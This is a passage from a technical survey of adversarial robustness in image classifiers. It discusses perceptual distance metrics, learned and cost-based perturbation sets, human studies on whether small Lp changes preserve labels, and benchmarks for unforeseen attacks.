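A filter that compares uploads with a library of banned pictures is more exposed, because it relies on the distance every time. Newer distances were no safer. DreamSim (2023) combines three large vision networks to predict which of two pictures people will find more similar to a third. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamSim agreed with human choices 96.16% of the time. Agreement fell to 46.27% after changes to the third picture of up to 0.5 in L2 norm, and to 0.93% when the limit was 2.0.

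Their replacement, LipSim, uses a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so changing one picture by an L2 norm of r can't change its LipSim distance to another picture by more than r. LipSim agreed with people 85.58% of the time without an attack and 72.20% under an attack with an L2 norm of 2.0. Certified agreement was much lower, reaching 23.46% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42) in a version tuned for it.

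Kettunen's group found an easier fix, which is to average LPIPS over many random shifts, flips, rescalings and colour changes of both images. The first attack then moved images about 3 times as far as the noisy copy, rather than 16 times, and the measure predicted human choices about as well as before.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between two pictures by comparing their internal descriptions in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They used adversarial training to retrain CLIP so that L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 hardly affect those descriptions. For one network, agreement with human choices rose from 85.1% to 91.1% on unaltered pictures, from zero to 71.8% under L-infinity attack, and from 0.1% to 70.6% under an L2 attack not used in training. On a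 second dataset, of small distorted patches, agreement under L-infinity attack was only 20.3%. In a test on filtering unsafe images, their distance kept 75% accuracy under attack, while competing distances fell below 40%.

LipSim and the retrained CLIP both use an Lp ball, even though they were meant to do better than Lp distance. This isn't circular, because it assumes only that some very small pixel changes make no difference to people, and the network supplies the rest of the measure. But the protection is still strongest in the norm and radius the designer chose.

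### Learning the set from examples

A model should be robust to fog and changes in lighting, but people easily notice both, so a measure of imperceptibility does not cover them. Nobody can write either as a short formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose learning the perturbation set from pairs of images in which one is a changed version of the other.

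They train several networks together as a conditional variational autoencoder. One network receives both pictures of a pair and compresses the change into a short list of numbers, z. Another, g, receives the original picture and z and tries to reproduce the changed one. Training also penalises lists that lie far from what a third network predicts from the original alone, so that values of z near this prediction represent plausible changes. The learned set is then

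$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\lVert z\rVert_2\le\epsilon\},$$

with z measured from the predicted centre. This is an L2 ball again, but in the space of codes, where a short step might mean thicker fog. A defender can therefore run PGD or randomised smoothing on z instead of on the pixels.

Wong and Kolter set two conditions for a learned set. For each recorded pair, it should contain something close to the changed picture, and a random draw from it should have a good chance of producing such a picture. They prove that a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder satisfies both. However, neither condition excludes pictures whose true label differs from the original's. A set containing every possible image would meet the first. The second counts against such a large set, because random draws from it would rarely look like real changes, but a set can meet the second and still contain some pictures with a different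 true label.

For CIFAR-10, they learned a set from twelve common corruptions, such as fog, blur and pixelation. Half of the recorded changes had codes within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2.

| Training | Clean images | The twelve corruptions | Three new corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
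| Directly on corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Adversarial training on the learned set lowers clean accuracy by just 0.6 points. At a radius of 3.9, it would be worthwhile if slightly more than 1% of inputs came from the assumed attacker. The last two columns overstate the method's benefit because the same generator produced the attacks in training and in testing. On the three new corruptions, which are a fairer test, the gain over ordinary training is still almost 22 points. Training on random draws from the set did nearly as well on these corruptions, at 89.6%, so searching for worst cases added little.

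A second experiment had models mark the materials in about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training directly on the photographs, adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy in the largest set from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under the recorded lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

Paired data is hard to collect, since someone has to record the same scene before and after the change. *Model-based robust deep learning* (2020), by Robey, Hassani and Pappas, avoids the need for pairs by learning to translate between two separate collections, such as pictures taken in clear weather and in snow. The translation model can then produce snowy versions of a training picture, and training searches for the versions that the classifier handles worst. Robey's 2025 thesis includes this approach, known as model-based robust training. Wong and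 Kolter argue that paired data let them learn more targeted and complex changes. Unpaired data also does less to prevent the translation from altering the object. For example, if the snowy collection contains more trucks, the model may add truck-like features along with the snow.

Both methods learn from recorded changes. A defender can photograph a room under 25 lighting conditions, but can't collect pairs for an attack that nobody has tried yet. The learned set may therefore model changes in weather very well but include little of what an attacker might do.

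### Measuring movement towards other classes

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called projected displacement, which uses the labelled training data that a defender already has and does not require pairs or human judgements of similarity. It measures a change by how far it moves an input towards a different class, and does not count movement in other directions.

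Take an input x and a direction u, written as a vector of length 1. The direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it leads to a valid input with a different true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance along u at which the label first changes. If U(x) is the set of unsafe directions, the threat of a change δ is

$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{u\in U(x)}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

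The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change δ goes in the direction u. A threat of 1 means that δ goes as far in some unsafe direction as the point where the label changes.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the only unsafe direction is (1, 0), and the class boundary is 2 units away in that direction. The change (1, 3) moves the input 1 unit towards the boundary, so its threat under projected displacement is 1/2 = 0.5. The change (3, 0) moves it 3 units, so its threat is 3/2 = 1.5. Under the L2 norm, (1, 3) is slightly larger than (3, 0), at 3.16 against 3, and under the L-infinity norm they are equal. Projected displacement also distinguishes (3, 0) from (−3, 0), which has zero threat. No norm can do this, because a change and its reverse have the same size under any norm.

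The result depends on the stipulation that only one direction is unsafe. If the boundary were a straight vertical line, every slanted direction that eventually crossed it would be unsafe too. One of these, about 36 degrees above the horizontal, meets the line after a distance of 2.47, and the change (1, 3) goes 2.57 in that direction. The threat of this change is then about 1.04, although it never crosses the line. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every change with an exact threat of at most 1 keeps the true label, but that limit also excludes some harmless changes, such as this one.

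The exact threat can't be computed because nobody knows where every true label changes. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore estimate it. They choose 50 representative training images from every class except x's own and treat the direction from x to each image as unsafe. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this gives 49,950 directions. They don't know where the label changes between x and a representative, so they assume it changes halfway.

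To test the estimate, they used common corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and compression as the safe changes, applying each at five levels of severity to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The unsafe changes were differences between pairs of photographs with different labels. With L-infinity, any limit low enough to exclude the unsafe changes also excluded many corruptions that leave the object easy to recognise. With projected displacement and DreamSim, it was possible to set a limit that allowed most corruptions and excluded the unsafe changes. The main exceptions were severe weather and digital corruptions, which scored as high threats on both measures and often destroy most of the picture's content.

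On this test, projected displacement does about as well as DreamSim and does not need a large pretrained network. But the results are averages for each corruption, which can hide individual failures, and replacing one photograph with another is an unsafe change that is easy to detect.

The estimate works less well for a change that alters only the object. A change can't go further in any direction than its own L2 length, so if the nearest representative of another class is a distance D away, the estimated threat is at most the length of the change divided by D/2. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple by a change of L2 length 19. For pictures of 224 × 224 pixels that typically differ by 0.3 in each value, D is about 116. The estimated threat would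 then be at most about 0.33, well under the limit of 1. It is too low because the estimate assumes that the true label changes halfway to a stored photograph of a pineapple, when the label actually changes long before the picture resembles any such photograph.

The training data also contain only the classes the designer labelled, so they give no unsafe direction towards an object outside those classes. The estimate needs the true label of x to identify images from other classes, so a defender can use it for training and testing but not to screen an unlabelled input after deployment.

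A defender can fix some of these problems by adding knowledge of the task to the measure. One variant counts only changes within the object's outline. In the paper's example, switching from the basic measure to this variant lowers the threat of corrupting the background from 1.4 to zero and raises the threat of corrupting the object from 0.68 to 1.78. A perturbation set built this way would cover attackers who can change the background freely, such as the one Gilmer and colleagues used against handwritten digits.

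Muthukumar and colleagues also tested ImageNet models from RobustBench against L-infinity changes of up to 16/255 that were also limited to a low threat. The best model's accuracy was 32%, compared with 25% without the threat limit, and another model's rose from 4% to 17%. Some rise was to be expected, because giving the attacker fewer options can't lower accuracy under the strongest possible attack. They ran AutoAttack and then moved its results into the smaller set, and they note that attacks designed for the new measure may lower these scores.

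### Working programs and affordable changes

A malware attacker is limited by the need to produce a working program, rather than by human vision or the position of other classes. A detector reads features extracted from a program, such as the permissions an app requests, and an attack computed on those features may require a combination that no working program has. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, therefore describes the attacker's options in the problem space, the space of real objects.

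They use four constraints. The attacker can apply only the available transformations, such as adding code to an app. The result must keep its original function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and withstand preprocessing. For example, an attacker gains nothing by adding code that never runs if the defender can recognise it and remove it before extracting features.

Changing a real object usually changes more features than the attacker wants. In an invented example, a detector flags any app that scores above zero, and a piece of malware scores 3. Each piece of code borrowed from a harmless app lowers the score by 2, but also requires a library that raises the score by 0.8. An attacker who worked from the features alone would expect two pieces to be enough. With the libraries included, two pieces leave the score at 0.6, so the attacker needs a third.

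Pierazzi and colleagues built such an attack for Android malware by transplanting code from harmless apps into it. The modified malware evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version that spread its decision over more features, so that an attacker would have to change more of them. That defense helps against an attacker who can change only a few features, but this attacker could add more code.

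A description based on a list of transformations leaves out attackers who have a tool missing from the list. It is also hard to train against, because the defender has to produce real programs that still work instead of adding numbers to a vector. Like an Lp ball, it still covers only attackers who start from an existing input.

Money can also limit an attacker. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, deals with models that read rows of a table, for instance to detect fraud. Such an attacker doesn't need his changes to be invisible, but he has to pay for them. If c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′ and v(x′) is what the attacker gains if x′ gets through, a defender can assume either of two limits:

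$$c(x,x')\le B \qquad\text{or}\qquad v(x')-c(x,x')\ge\tau.$$

Under the first, the attacker has a fixed budget B. Under the second, he attacks only if his profit is at least τ.

Suppose a fraudster can make a payment appear to come from a different device for $5, or use a card from another country for $60 (both prices are invented). Tables often give each option its own column, with a 1 for the option that applies and a 0 for the rest. Either change then alters two entries by 1, so both changes are the same size in every Lp norm. An attacker with a budget of $50 can afford only the first. An attacker who wants to make a profit would pay for both to get a $200 payment through, but would change only the device for a $40 payment. The perturbation set therefore depends on the size of the payment, and robustness matters most to the defender on large payments.

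This approach works better than the others for attackers who choose their own starting point, because the defender can include the cost of setting up a new account. But it requires reliable estimates of prices and gains. A service that sells stolen cards in bulk could cut the $60 to a few dollars, and a model trained for the old price would then face a larger set of profitable attacks. The profit limit is also of little use for modeling someone who attacks out of spite.

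### Could a distance match the true labels?

Tramèr and colleagues set out what a perfect measure would have to do. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every input x, anything with the same label as x is closer to it than anything with a different label. If O gives the true label, this means

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)\quad\text{whenever}\quad O(x_1)=O(x)\neq O(x_2).$$

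Under a better measure of change, a photograph of a goldfinch would have to be closer to every other photograph of a goldfinch, in any pose or light, than to the same photograph with the bird replaced by a pineapple.

They prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had one could store one labelled picture from each class, a thousand in total for ImageNet, and give any new image the label of the closest stored picture. If the new image shows a goldfinch, alignment guarantees that the stored goldfinch is closer to it than any of the other 999 pictures. This nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore always be right, even under attack.

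The proof also works in the other direction, so solving either problem solves the other. Anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance that is 0 when two inputs get the same label and 1 when they don't.

A defender needs much less than an aligned measure, which has to rank every pair of inputs, however far apart. It is enough to have a set of label-preserving changes around each input, even if the set leaves some out. For a photograph of an ordinary object, the set might contain shifts of one pixel. The proof doesn't rule out such sets, because they don't provide a classifier. With a thousand stored photographs and their one-pixel shifts, nearly every new photograph would match none of them and get no label.

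An Lp ball with a small enough radius contains only harmless changes. But a ball large enough to include other harmless changes, such as lines drawn across digits, also includes images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits to make such images and asked people to label them.

With a limit of 1, exact projected displacement allows only changes that preserve the label, but computing it requires the true labels. Its estimate and the neural distances can be computed, but they don't guarantee that the label is preserved. Some changes in the problem space preserve it by construction. For example, adding code that never runs can't alter what a program does, so a defender can know that the label is unchanged without having a perfect malware detector.

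However, changes that are safe individually aren't always safe in combination. Rotating a handwritten 6 by ten degrees leaves it a 6, but doing so eighteen times turns it into a 9. A defender who expects attackers to combine changes therefore still has to limit the total rotation, which requires knowing at what angle people stop reading the digit as a 6.

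## Does Lp distance track what people see?

A researcher could show people rotated digits to find the angle at which they stop reading a 6 as a 6, and similar experiments can test Lp balls. Goodfellow's labelling argument depends on every image inside the ball having the same true label as the original. A defender who wants the ball to cover all harmless changes also needs images that look the same to be close together in the chosen norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that both conditions fail, so a small Lp distance is neither sufficient nor necessary for two images to look alike.

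### Alike but far apart

Suppose a picture of 32 × 32 pixels shows a white square, 16 pixels wide, on a black background. If the square moves one pixel to the right, a column of 16 pixels at its left edge turns black, and a column next to its right edge turns white. With three colour values per pixel, 96 values change by 1. The L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8. The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 0.031 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Yet most people would see no difference unless they compared the two pictures side by side.

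The same is true of photographs. Sharif and colleagues describe a dog and a horse, in pictures of the same size, that an attacker rotated and shifted slightly until a network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87.

An image can also keep its label after changes that are easy to see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric masks into ten classes. They averaged more than 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, though each level had only 25 photographs.

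Enlarging the ball does not solve this problem either. An L2 radius of 16 might cover the shifted dog, but in the experiments below, people already misread many CIFAR-10 images at an L2 distance of 6 from the original.

### When people notice a change

Many papers justify the Lp ball by saying that people can't see changes inside it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured attacks with a pixel norm. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none gave evidence that the norm matched human perception.

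They then tested the idea on three photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

The experiment can rule out every Lp norm at once. If a change alters s numbers by the same amount a, its size in the p-norm is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=a\,s^{1/p}.$$

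Two changes that alter the same number of values, s, by the same amount, a, have the same Lp size whatever p is. If some Lp norm matched perception, people would notice both at the same a. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 levels out of 255, but the changes around the eyes at 37. No choice of p explains the difference, because an Lp norm doesn't depend on where in the picture the changes are.

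The results also suggest that 8/255 isn't the limit of what people can see, at least in pictures of this size. In a photograph of a macaw, people noticed a shift of every value towards mid-grey at about 8.5 levels, but they noticed the pattern from a PGD attack when its typical size was only about 2 levels. However, participants could look back at the original as often as they liked, which a person inspecting a single suspicious picture can't do. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which surveyed 330 people on whether they could spot attacked images, used a change of 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed picture.

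None of this refutes the labelling argument, because someone who notices a faint pattern over a picture of a macaw still sees a macaw. Goodfellow never required changes to be invisible, so testing his version of the assumption means asking people what they think the picture shows.

### Close together but labelled differently

Sharif and colleagues ran such a test for each of three norms. One group of participants saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes. Nobody saw more than one version of an image, so if the groups disagreed about what it showed, the versions must have looked different.

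For L0, a member of the team manually edited handwritten digits, trying to change as few pixels as possible. For L2 and L-infinity, a program attacked one of the Madry group's CIFAR-10 models, guided by structural similarity, which tracks human judgements of image quality. The program kept the similarity high for one group of participants and low for the other, while keeping the norm within the same limit.

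| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At an L2 distance of exactly 6, people's average accuracy against the original label was 89% or 57%, depending on the direction of the change. People who saw the edited digits were also confident in their answers, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale, so they were seeing a different digit rather than struggling to read a blurred one.

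The three studies had three groups each, and the groups add up to 399 people, although Sharif and colleagues give 299 in the abstract of the published workshop version. The choice of distances is a more serious limitation. The L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and the L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. Sen and colleagues add that naming the object in a thumbnail is a poor test of whether someone would notice a small change in a full-sized picture. That objection matters for claims about invisibility, but it doesn't affect the finding that people gave different labels.

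### The smallest change that alters the label

Whether a radius is safe depends on the image. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest label-changing distance at an input x as

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{O(x),\bot\}\},$$

where O gives the true label and ⊥ stands for an image that people can't label at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has an L2 length of 2, while moving the 3 sideways by one pixel has a length of 6. A model that is robust up to a radius of 1.5 may still misread the shifted 3. If the defender raises the radius to 6 to cover the shift, the ball also contains the 5. A model that gives the same answer throughout the ball then calls the 5 a 3. This is called an invariance adversarial example, because the prediction stays the same even though the true label has changed.

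At a radius between 2 and 6, the model has to misclassify the 5 and may still misclassify the shifted 3. Only a distance aligned with the true labels would remove the problem. The distance ε\* also varies from image to image, but a benchmark normally applies one radius to all of them. A radius that is safe for every image has to be below the smallest ε\* in the dataset, so it will be unnecessarily small for most images.

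Distances between images in a dataset are not enough to estimate ε\* reliably, because an attacker can make images that are not in the dataset, including ones that lie between two stored digits. Goodfellow's figure of 0.76 for the closest pair of different MNIST digits therefore does not show that the usual L-infinity radius of 0.3 is safe.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for images of this kind. For each of 100 test digits, their program rotated and shifted each training digit from the other classes slightly to line it up with the test digit, then picked the closest match. It then altered the test digit to look more like that match, using the full permitted change. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

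Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on the same new label. The evaluators were reliable on unmodified digits, agreeing unanimously on 98 out of 100.

| L-infinity limit | Label changed, automated images | Label changed, images made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
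| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An L0 version of the program changed the label in 55% of cases, typically by altering about 26 of the 784 pixels.

A model certified by Zhang and colleagues often disagreed with people about these images. Their proof guarantees at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under every L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the automated images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It matched the labels people gave 63% of the time according to the detailed results, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the images made by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

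A model that never changes its answer would get roughly these scores, since people changed theirs on 37% and 88% of the images. The proof is correct, but it uses the original label as the right answer everywhere in the ball, even where people see another digit.

Robust training also made this failure more common. Among the automatically generated images at radius 0.3 that people labeled differently from the originals, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and the Madry group's model never did. Models trained with larger radii agreed with people less often, and even those trained with radii below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network. The comparison includes only images that changed people's answers, so the percentages rest on a small sample.

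A model can ignore the difference between digits and still score well on the test set, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how clean MNIST is. Its digits are centred and upright, and most pixels are close to black or white. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is therefore a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8. A change of 0.4 moves few pixels across that threshold, so the clue remains useful under attack. A person wouldn't use it to recognise an 8, and in altered digits it can fail to match the label. When the researchers added rotations and shifts to the training, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

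The experiment shows that the usual MNIST radii are too large, but it doesn't show the same for photographs, where researchers train and test at much smaller radii. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models had become robust to large changes.

### CIFAR-10 at the standard radius

Bartoldson and colleagues came to the labelling problem by asking how far more data and larger networks could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the resulting loss to formulas such as

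$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate, with B and E depending on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

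To explain the remaining tenth, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an AI model that can classify pictures, labelled the attacked images and reported their confidence. The three people then labelled the clean originals.

If people labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, which implies that they got about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images right. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the network. Some of these images clearly show another animal, and the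 rest show nothing recognisable.

By this count, 727 attacked images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fit their labels, which is slightly below the usual summary of about a tenth. People also make ordinary mistakes on pictures this small. Their accuracy on the 2,629 images was 25% lower than on the clean originals, so they must have misread at least a tenth of the originals. If the 25% means percentage points, the attack accounts for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points that people lost overall.

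The study also errs in the other direction by assuming that people would correctly label every image on which the model kept the original label. Some of those images could be invariance adversarial examples, which the benchmark counts as successes for the model. The figure of 90.46% is therefore an upper estimate of how people would do.

The study tested only three people, all on the research team, so it can't give a precise ceiling. Its agreement with the formula's prediction is encouraging but may be partly luck. The formula extrapolates far beyond any network trained so far, while the human figure comes from attacks on one particular model. Attacks on a more robust model might produce images that mislead people more often.

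### The choice of model to attack

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, show how much an attack's effect on people depends on the model attacked. They altered ImageNet photographs to change a network's answer, using both an ordinary network and adversarially trained ones. They then showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

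At an L2 limit of 30, changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were made with a network trained to resist L2 changes of up to 3, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. The attacks could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which they named 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a picture of that animal, within the same limit, did not steer people in this way. The attacks' effect varied little across viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

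Both sets of changes lie in the same ball. Most directions in it don't change how people label the picture, and an attack on an ordinary network tends to find those. An attack on a robust network is more likely to find the few directions that do change the label, because the network no longer responds to much of the noise that people ignore. This is probably why the assumption that the ball preserves labels looked safer when most models were easy to fool.

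The photographs have 150,528 numbers, so an L2 length of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255 in each. That is well over twice the CIFAR-10 limit. People needed a change about twice as strong as a comparable robust network did to be misled equally often. The study shows that high resolution alone does not make pictures safe. It gives people more detail to rely on, but it also gives the attacker more numbers to change.

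An earlier experiment found a weaker effect with networks that had no special defence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once, after adding a blur that imitates the human retina. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and chose between two options such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on pictures with L-infinity changes of 32/255 than on clean ones. For the cat-and-dog and vegetable pictures, they also made clearly more mistakes than when the researchers turned the same changes upside down before adding them, so the noise alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

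Elsayed and colleagues maintain that the true label stayed the same, because a person with unlimited time would usually still give it. Their evidence is mainly their own inspection of the pictures. If they are right, a change four times the CIFAR-10 limit can leave a photograph's label intact when the attacked networks are not robust. The result also shows that what people see depends on how long they look, so a label that holds up under careful study may not hold for someone who glances at a screen.

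*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical about such findings. It reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the answer options and the selection of images. People may pick the network's answer because of a superficial feature, such as colour, when the alternatives fit even less well. This is a reason for caution about two-option tests, but it is less of a problem for Gaziv and colleagues, who offered nine options, always including the original category, and used the same options in their comparison with an ordinary network.

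Later work has added little direct evidence on whether labels change inside the standard balls. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines a defence that combines a network's predictions at several resolutions. The paper reports that attacks within 8/255 that fooled the model also changed what people saw "not infrequently". This fits the pattern in the CIFAR-10 study, but it is an informal observation without a count.

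Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks divide images into classes as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 realistic images on which two robust ImageNet models gave opposite answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, while the other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

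The headline result is weaker than it looks, because if two models always disagree and a person must side with one of them, the pair's average agreement with people has to be 50%. The design could only show whether one model agreed with people more than another, and none did by more than a few points. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images didn't have to stay close to any original, so the study doesn't test a particular radius. But it does show that robust models, despite finding changes that mislead people, still place class boundaries differently than people do.

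### Which radii keep the label

On MNIST, the assumption fails for at least a fifth to a quarter of digits at the usual L-infinity radius of 0.3, and at 0.4 a person with an image editor can make it fail for most of them. L0 limits of a few dozen pixels are no more reliable. A very high robust score at these radii may mean that a model ignores real differences between digits.

On CIFAR-10, the assumption that perturbations within the L∞ ball don't change the class people see holds for over 90% of images at 8/255, even when the attack targets a leading robust model. It no longer holds at 0.1 (about 25/255), and Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255 were enough to turn one class gradually into another. None of the human studies covered here tested the L2 ball of radius 0.5, but it is probably safe for nearly all images because it allows less than a third of the L2 length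 that the 8/255 ball does, and a twelfth of the length that Sharif and colleagues tested.

For ImageNet, RobustBench uses an L-infinity radius of 4/255. On an image of the usual size, a change within that radius has an L2 norm of at most about 6, a fifth of the limit at which Gaziv and colleagues misled most people. None of these experiments found label changes at that radius, but none used a strong robust model to search for them there. At 16/255, the assumption that the label stays the same is doubtful. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case where a patterned change of that size made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

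The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores 73.71%, so invalid images do not yet prevent further improvement, but they do affect how much is possible. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, the same model scored 79.49% and their estimate of human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The gap between the model and people is then about 17 points, compared with about 26 points between the model's ordinary score and 100%. Removing the same images for every model would be unfair, because AutoAttack makes a new set of images for each model it tests, and a weaker model's failures may include far fewer that would mislead a person.

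## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

The leading CIFAR-10 model resists L-infinity changes of 8/255 on almost three quarters of test images, and most images keep their labels at that radius. If such a model also resisted most other harmless changes, a defender who chose the wrong norm would lose little. But if it resisted only changes inside the L-infinity ball, the defender could learn almost nothing from its score about how well it would withstand an attacker who rotates or recolours the image.

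### Rotations and colours

*A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, published in 2017 by Logan Engstrom, Brandon Tran and colleagues, was an early test of perturbations outside the Lp ball. A rotation combined with horizontal and vertical shifts has only three parameters, so the researchers could search by brute force for a combination that a network misclassified. These transformations were enough to cause errors in ordinary image classifiers.

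Even a one-pixel shift can move an image far outside the usual L-infinity ball, so there is little reason to expect L-infinity training to help against small spatial changes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on perceptual training, L-infinity training gave almost no protection against small bends of the image.

The result for colour was quite different. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, an attack that applies a single function from old colours to new ones to every pixel, so that all the reds in a picture might become slightly lighter together. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, the L-infinity-trained network withstood a recolouring attack on more than half of the images. Unlike a bend, a mild recolouring probably stays in or near the L-infinity ball, because it changes each pixel value only a little.

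### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to measure this more systematically. It has six test attacks, which defenders are asked not to use in training:

| Attack | What it changes |
|---|---|
| L1 | Pixel values, within a limit on the sum of the changes |
| Elastic | The positions of pixels, by warping the image smoothly |
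| JPEG | The frequencies that the JPEG format stores, within an L-infinity limit |
| Fog | The parameters of a program that draws fog |
| Snow | The brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes |
| Gabor | The orientation and other settings of a striped noise pattern |

The attacker optimises each of these perturbations against the model, so the snow is the most harmful the attacker can find. It was lighter than random snow but more damaging.

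To compare attacks of different kinds, the researchers had to decide how strong each should be. An L2-trained network seemed to resist elastic warping well when the warps were small, and failed when they were larger. They therefore tested each attack at six strengths, and divided the model's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that very attack had achieved:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

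M is the model being tested, and ATA is the accuracy of the specially trained models. In an invented example, if networks trained on Snow average 60% accuracy over the six strengths and M averages 30%, M scores 50, meaning it is half as robust to Snow as a defender who knew about the attack could have made it. The benchmark's main score is the mean over all six attacks.

They trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against a single attack. The table shows some of them, along with a network trained on two norms at once. Radii are in colour levels out of 255, so an L2 radius of 2,400 corresponds to a typical change of about 6 levels in each colour value of the image.

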